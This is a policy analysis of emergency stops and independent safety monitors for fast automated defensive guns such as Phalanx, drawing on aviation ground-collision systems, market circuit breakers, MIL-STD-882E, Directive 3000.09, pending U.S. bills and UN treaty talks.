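Auto GCAS has a good record. According to the U.S. Air Force, tests that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real ones, the true failure rate was probably below about 1 in 560. By July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory had credited the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), so these crashes were an obvious target for automation. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026, and the Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornets, according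 to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Earlier warning systems had failed partly because they gave too many false warnings. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) noted in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots soon learned to "tune out" these warnings. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

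In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable, to find out what the pilots would regard as interference. Based on the results, the designers let the system take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. By then, a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

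Auto GCAS also lets pilots choose between two safety margins, the smaller one for low flying. A gun's monitor could similarly have strict settings for exercises and looser ones for combat.

The comparison with a gun is also weaker because the ground is mapped, doesn't move and isn't disguised. Pulling up is nearly always safe, whereas a gun that stops firing may let a missile through. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that Auto GCAS switches itself off when it can't verify its sensors, so that it doesn't fly a healthy jet into the ground. A gun monitor that did the same would let the gun keep firing unsupervised. That may be the right choice for a ship under attack, but on a firing range the gun should stop if its monitor fails.

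### How the American military classifies gun software

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, classifies software partly by whether a person or another system can intervene in time. The standard covers every kind of military equipment, so the gun examples in the table are interpretations of it.

| Category | What the software does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
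| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention | Automatic fire in bursts too short to interrupt, with no monitor |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to act | Automatic fire with a fast, independent monitor |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | Fire that needs an operator's approval, with backup checks |
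| 4. Influential | Informs the operator, who doesn't have to act to prevent an accident | A display of barrel wear |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazards and provides no safety information | A training log |

Under this scheme, a gun stays in category 1 if its supervisor can't react in time, but a fast monitor could move it out of that category. The standard also ranks safety measures from most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, changing the design to reduce it, engineered devices, warnings, and procedures and training. A monitor is an engineered device, while a person with a stop button depends on warnings and training. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could cause death or serious injury.

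A monitor doesn't make the gun's own software easier to approve. When an accident could kill someone, categories 1 and 2 require engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to do in-depth safety testing. They can skip the code analysis only in category 3. This is stricter than the run-time assurance approach, but sensible for a gun whose monitor can't catch every mistake.

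The 2012 edition of the standard, MIL-STD-882E, is still in force with minor changes. The current version, Change 1, is the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a Pentagon working group then found 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition, 882F, needed further approval. The U.S. Air Force's safety instruction *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) still cited 882E in May 2026.

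### Circuit breakers in financial markets

Stock exchanges also stop machines that act faster than people can follow. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. Much shorter pauses can work too. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major share-index contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

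In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop in place when its faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to find the cause.

A market halt stops buyers and sellers alike, and they can usually trade later at little cost, but stopping a gun doesn't stop the missile it is defending against. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did after the flash crash, but nobody can call back a round once it has been fired.

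People can also change their behavior in response to what triggers an automatic stop. China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it halted trading twice. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the next halt. An enemy who learned what tripped a gun's monitor would also have reason to exploit it, for example by imitating a friendly aircraft's signal.

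### Ten false stops for each true one

Even a very accurate monitor can be wrong most of the times it trips, because faults are rare. Suppose one engagement in 10,000 is faulty, and the monitor catches 99% of the faults but also stops one correct engagement in 1,000. In a million engagements, it would make 99 true stops and about 1,000 false ones.

| Faulty engagements | True stops per million | False stops per million | Share of stops that are right |
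|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

Whether a 9% chance of a real fault justifies a stop depends on how much harm a false stop would do. In the earlier illustrations, a ship that might be firing at a friendly jet should stop only if it is at least 91% likely to be wrong, so this monitor would do more harm than good there. A gun near a town, firing at a rocket that will land in an empty field, should stop if it is even 2% likely to be wrong. In an exercise, a false stop wastes only a few minutes, so the monitor is well worth having.

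For 91% of its stops to be correct when only one engagement in 10,000 is faulty, the monitor could make no more than about one false stop in 100,000 correct engagements. Showing this with reasonable confidence would take about 300,000 engagements without a false stop, far more than any navy could fire. But engineers could test the monitor on recorded radar tracks, or connect it to working guns for months without letting it cut the circuit.

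If three monitors had the same error rates as a single monitor and their errors were independent, stopping the gun only when at least two agreed would cut false stops from about 1,000 per million engagements to three and catch nearly every fault. If one false alarm in ten affected all three monitors at once, there would still be about 100 false stops per million engagements, or one for each true stop.

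A false stop also matters less if it is brief. If the monitor interrupts the gun for 0.2 seconds, checks again and lets it continue, Phalanx loses 15 rounds and a missile flying at 300 metres a second gets 60 metres closer. Brief stops would suit noisy measurements such as a flickering radar track.

Ground-collision systems can keep both missed collisions and unnecessary interventions rare. In simulations, a design described in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) prevented 99.88% of collisions without any unnecessary interventions. A gun's direction check might do nearly as well because it compares two angles, but a check for friendly aircraft depends on much less reliable information.

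### When the monitor shares the gun's mistake

A monitor can be mechanically separate from the gun and still fail with it if both use the same data. After a Taiwanese air force F-16 without an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) crashed into the sea in January 2026, people asked whether the system would have saved the pilot. A former F-16 instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer, so it can't act if that computer has failed.

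A monitor that used the gun's own radar could have the same errors as the gun. When the frigate Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff, such a monitor would have found a valid track and a gun pointing straight at it. Simple checks can catch some bad data. Hobbs and colleagues mention watching for missing "heartbeat" signals, which show that a component is still running, and rejecting values outside a reasonable range. But a range check could miss a friendly jet wrongly labelled as a missile, because the jet's speed and course may be reasonable.

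Checking the target with a different kind of sensor gives stronger protection. An infrared camera, for example, wouldn't have picked up the radar interference behind the Patriot's F-18 accident. But the camera has its own weaknesses, especially in fog and cloud, so designers have to choose between a monitor that disarms the gun whenever the camera can't confirm the target and one that lets the gun fire in bad weather without the extra protection.

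The gun accidents described earlier show how much depends on information from outside the gun:

| Accident | Direction check | Valid-track check | Friend in the line of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohatlha, 2007 | Yes | No, the guns were in manual | Yes, if the monitor had the crews' positions |
| El Paso, 1989 | No | No, the gun was tracking the falling drone | Yes, with the Iwo Jima's position |
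| Jarrett, 1991 | No | No, the gun was tracking chaff | Yes, with the Missouri's position |
| Yugiri, 1996 | No | No, the gun was tracking the jet | Yes, with the jet's position |

The direction check would have helped only at Lohatlha, where a part broke. In the three naval accidents, the gun was pointing at what it was tracking, so only a check for friendly forces could have stopped it.

Engineers can't solve this problem by making the monitor better at recognising targets, because a monitor that could tell a friendly jet from a missile in any conditions would need sensors and software at least as complex as the gun's and would be just as hard to verify. If such a monitor existed, it would make more sense to use it to choose the gun's targets.

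## What laws and military rules require

American policy and the bills that members of Congress introduced in 2026 deal mainly with whether a gun has a working stop. They are vague about whether anyone must have time to use it, and several exempt fast defensive guns from some or all of their requirements.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version (2023) covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. Phalanx in automatic mode fits that description.

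Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must finish each engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Its controls must make sense to a trained operator, show the state of the system and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

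The directive requires a working stop but doesn't require it to be fast. A gun could have clear shutdown procedures and still fire 150 rounds while a surprised operator reacted. The directive's limit on duration also doesn't specify a maximum time, so a commander could intend a Phalanx engagement to last until the magazine is empty.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is also a weaker requirement than it may sound. The 2012 version of the directive did not require a "human in the loop" or use that phrase, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A crew can exercise its judgment when it switches the gun to automatic, before any target appears.

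New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Such attacks leave very little time to respond or involve too many incoming weapons for people to handle. The exemption covers only weapons meant to fire at equipment, such as missiles, and not at people. Phalanx on a ship and C-RAM at an army base both qualify, so they don't need the senior review, but their designers must still provide a way to stop them.

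The directive's definition of a supervised weapon comes closest to setting a time requirement. The operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. A Phalanx firing over empty sea could meet that test even if its operator needs five seconds to stop it. If a friendly jet is in front of the gun and the first 150 rounds would bring it down, an operator who needs two seconds would be too late. On a strict reading, the gun would not count as supervised and would lose its exemption. The Pentagon is unlikely to read its rule that way, because ship defences are the standard example of a supervised weapon. But the wording gives a reviewer good reason to ask how many rounds a gun fires before its operator can stop it.

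The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

The memorandum also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can disable such a system. For a gun, this would rule out a remote off switch controlled by the manufacturer. That seems sensible, since the crew would still have its own stop, and an enemy who broke into the manufacturer's network could otherwise disarm the gun.

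Official statements about human control are still hard to reconcile with what the weapons do. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", known as having a human on the loop, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the official's statement can be true only if Phalanx doesn't count as AI.

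### The HALO Act

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026, would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law and make parts of it stricter. Whether Phalanx counts as AI would matter much more under this bill.

Each weapon would have to finish its engagements within a set time and area, and against a set group of targets. If it couldn't keep to those limits, it would have to end the engagement. Trained operators would need clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions".

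The HALO Act would make restarting a gun harder than it is now. Under the directive, a gun can continue once the operator has given further input, which might be just one press of a button. The Act would first require the operator and commander to assess what was wrong and recommend changes. That suits a gun with a broken mount. But if a Phalanx reached its time limit with a missile two kilometres away, the missile would hit the ship in about seven seconds, long before anyone finished an assessment. Crews could avoid this by setting very generous limits, but those would do little to contain a mistake.

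Other parts of the bill deal with causes of late intervention that a better stop button can't fix. A weapon would have to show its operators the quality of its input data in real time or close to it. Such a warning could have helped the sailors on the cruiser Gettysburg, who didn't know that their identification equipment was faulty. An unmanned weapon that lost communications would not be allowed to choose new targets by itself, but it could keep engaging a target an operator had already selected. If an unattended turret counts as an unmanned platform, this rule would partly determine what it should do when its data link fails.

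The design requirements don't include a minimum time for a person to respond, and they apply only to weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. Phalanx compares a contact's course and speed with fixed limits, which few engineers would now call AI. However, the bill uses a definition from a 2020 law that covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. A lawyer could argue that Phalanx makes such decisions when it selects targets. A turret trained to recognise drones in camera images is a much clearer case. The distinction makes little sense for emergency stops, because a gun can fire 75 rounds a second with either kind of software.

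Like the directive, the HALO Act exempts supervised local defences from the advance review but not from the design requirements. The exemption doesn't apply if the weapon's "engagement zone" covers densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Reviewers would then have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings.

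This would be an improvement, because a C-RAM beside a city endangers far more bystanders than a Phalanx in mid-ocean. But the bill doesn't define "engagement zone". If the zone covers only the area where a naval Phalanx can reliably hit a target, a port three kilometres away would be outside the zone, but the rounds could still reach it.

The certificate also has a gap because it covers only identification. A gun that never mistook an aircraft for a rocket could still drop unexploded shells on houses, although the rest of the review would have to consider risks to civilians. The rule also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. The cruiser Lake Erie's gun was presumably meant for the open sea, but it fired two rounds while the ship was berthed at Pearl Harbor.

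### The House bill and the annual defence bill

In July 2026, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and other House members introduced H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the word "or", a person who only supervises the weapon would satisfy the requirement.

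For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets using a source that doesn't rely on AI. There would be no time for that check when a gun is three seconds from firing, but the bill exempts missile defence and systems that intercept munitions. How far the exemption covers anti-drone turrets depends on what counts as a munition. The same turret may fire at drones that explode on impact, which arguably count, and at reconnaissance drones, which don't.

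The bill would also make the Pentagon identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). This matters in practice. After the Gettysburg opened fire on a friendly jet, the watch captain gave no stop order for almost five minutes. Choosing the responsible person in advance takes no time away from a crew under attack, so the exemption is too broad if it also frees defensive weapons from this duty.

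The annual defence bill is a more likely route into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that emphasises human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that commanders would exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, and that nobody could use autonomous technology to apply it "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

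That last phrase closely follows Directive 3000.09 and has the same weakness. Putting it into law would still matter, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, as the president has told it to, but only Congress can change a statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the proposed five-second minimum, went further in a letter to the armed services committees, asking Congress to ensure that service members hold final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

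The House passed its version of the defence bill in July 2026, but the Senate's version stalled. The HALO Act and H.R. 9729 both went to committee. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### International law and the treaty talks

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The protocol's definition of an attack includes violence in defence, so the duty covers defensive guns. But the duty begins only when somebody realises the mistake, and with Phalanx that may be after the gun has fired its last round. The duty also exists to protect civilians, so it has little bearing on a gun that fires at a friendly jet. Neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined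 the protocol, though many lawyers think this duty binds every state.

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the convention's group of government experts was working on in December 2025, recommended that states ensure autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner", can destroy or disable themselves, or both.

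The draft left "timely" undefined. The alternative is even weaker for a gun, because an army could argue that C-RAM complies because its shells self-destruct, even if the operator has no useful stop. Another, more practical recommendation was that states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. A limit on the number of engagements could have prevented the death on the Iwo Jima in 1989.

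On 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its final report by consensus, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph on the manufacture of unlawful weapons from the draft. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

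Fast defensive guns fall within the group's description of an autonomous weapon. In den Bosch told delegates, according to a UN transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A weapon qualifies if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks targets within that class. A Phalanx crew chooses such a class when it sets the speeds that count as threatening. States could still agree to exclude such guns later.

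Several governments define human control of these weapons loosely. Türkiye said on record that the text shouldn't require constant, direct human control, and that it permits autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, including for self-protection. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, China said that one feature of a lethal autonomous weapon is that it can't be stopped once it has started. By that standard, almost any gun with an off switch would avoid regulation, no matter how late the switch took effect.

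Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for much tighter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. It also suggests using them only where there are no civilians. A ship's Phalanx could operate under these limits, at least far from other traffic, but a C-RAM system near a town might not be able to.

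The Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general have both urged governments to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven countries proposed opening negotiations, but the convention's review conference in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on a Swiss broadcaster, gives the verb as "develop" and reports that some delegations had objected to "negotiate". "Elaborate" and "develop" may both be translations of the French *élaborer*. Under either wording, governments have not committed themselves to binding rules.

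### Whether to exempt defensive guns

The American and international texts differ considerably in how they treat guns like Phalanx:

| Rule | Working stop | Time to use it | Fast defensive guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, in force | Required | Damage must not become "unacceptable" first | Covered, but exempt from senior review |
| HALO Act, proposed | Required | No minimum in the design rules | Covered if they use AI. Exempt from review except near civilians |
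| H.R. 9729, proposed | Somebody must be responsible for stopping | Non-AI target check for five years | Exempt when intercepting missiles or other munitions |
| Treaty draft, December 2025 | Recommended, with self-destruction as an alternative | "Timely" | Covered |

Lack of time, the usual argument for exempting these guns, is a good reason to waive requirements that apply during an engagement, such as a compulsory delay or a second check of the target. A review held months or years before the gun fires takes no time in combat, and a working stop takes none unless the crew use it, so the argument doesn't justify exempting the gun from either. The directive and the HALO Act both keep the requirement for a stop but waive the review.

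The Pentagon has ways other than waiving the review to get new weapons quickly to troops under attack. The need for speed is a better argument for a waiver, since a base that drones attack every night can't wait a year for three officials in Washington to review a weapon. A memorandum on counter-drone weapons, summarized in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, directs officials to use interim or conditional approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the defence secretary corrected and reissued such guidance in November 2026. A conditional approval could let a new turret defend a remote base while reviewers decided whether it was safe near a town.

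The memorandum also tells the services not to repeat a safety review of a weapon they have already checked for the same use, unless a material change has added a new risk. This avoids unnecessary work, as long as reviewers count a move from the desert to the edge of a town as a material change. Even with the same gun and targets, stray shells could land in the town.

Supporters of an exemption also point out that the target is normally a machine with nobody inside. But an exemption based on the intended target would not account for the danger to anyone behind it. The El Paso and the Jarrett were both firing at uncrewed targets when their rounds hit crewed ships. At Lohatlha, the crews were aiming by hand, so a rule about autonomous weapons might not have applied. Faults like the one at Lohatlha are a matter for general safety standards such as MIL-STD-882E.

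The case against an exemption is strongest near civilians, but it doesn't justify banning the guns there. The people endangered by a turret's stray rounds in Kyiv may be the same people the drone would have killed, and stopping the gun could lead to more deaths than letting it fire. The risk to civilians does justify reviewing where missed shells and wreckage will fall and which approaching aircraft the gun might mistake for a target. The HALO Act would come close to requiring such a review if Congress defined the engagement zone as everywhere the gun's rounds can land.

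Anti-drone turrets should have to meet one more condition to be exempt from full review. The directive exempts guns meant to fire at equipment, but a machine gun on a motorised mount can aim at a person just as easily. It is safer to judge a weapon by what it can do, as the treaty experts chose to, than by what its owner intends. A turret could qualify for the exemption if it had a mechanical stop that kept its barrel above head height. The gun would then be unable to hit a drone flying close to the ground, so a commander who needed protection from low-flying drones would have to remove the stop and put the turret through the full review.
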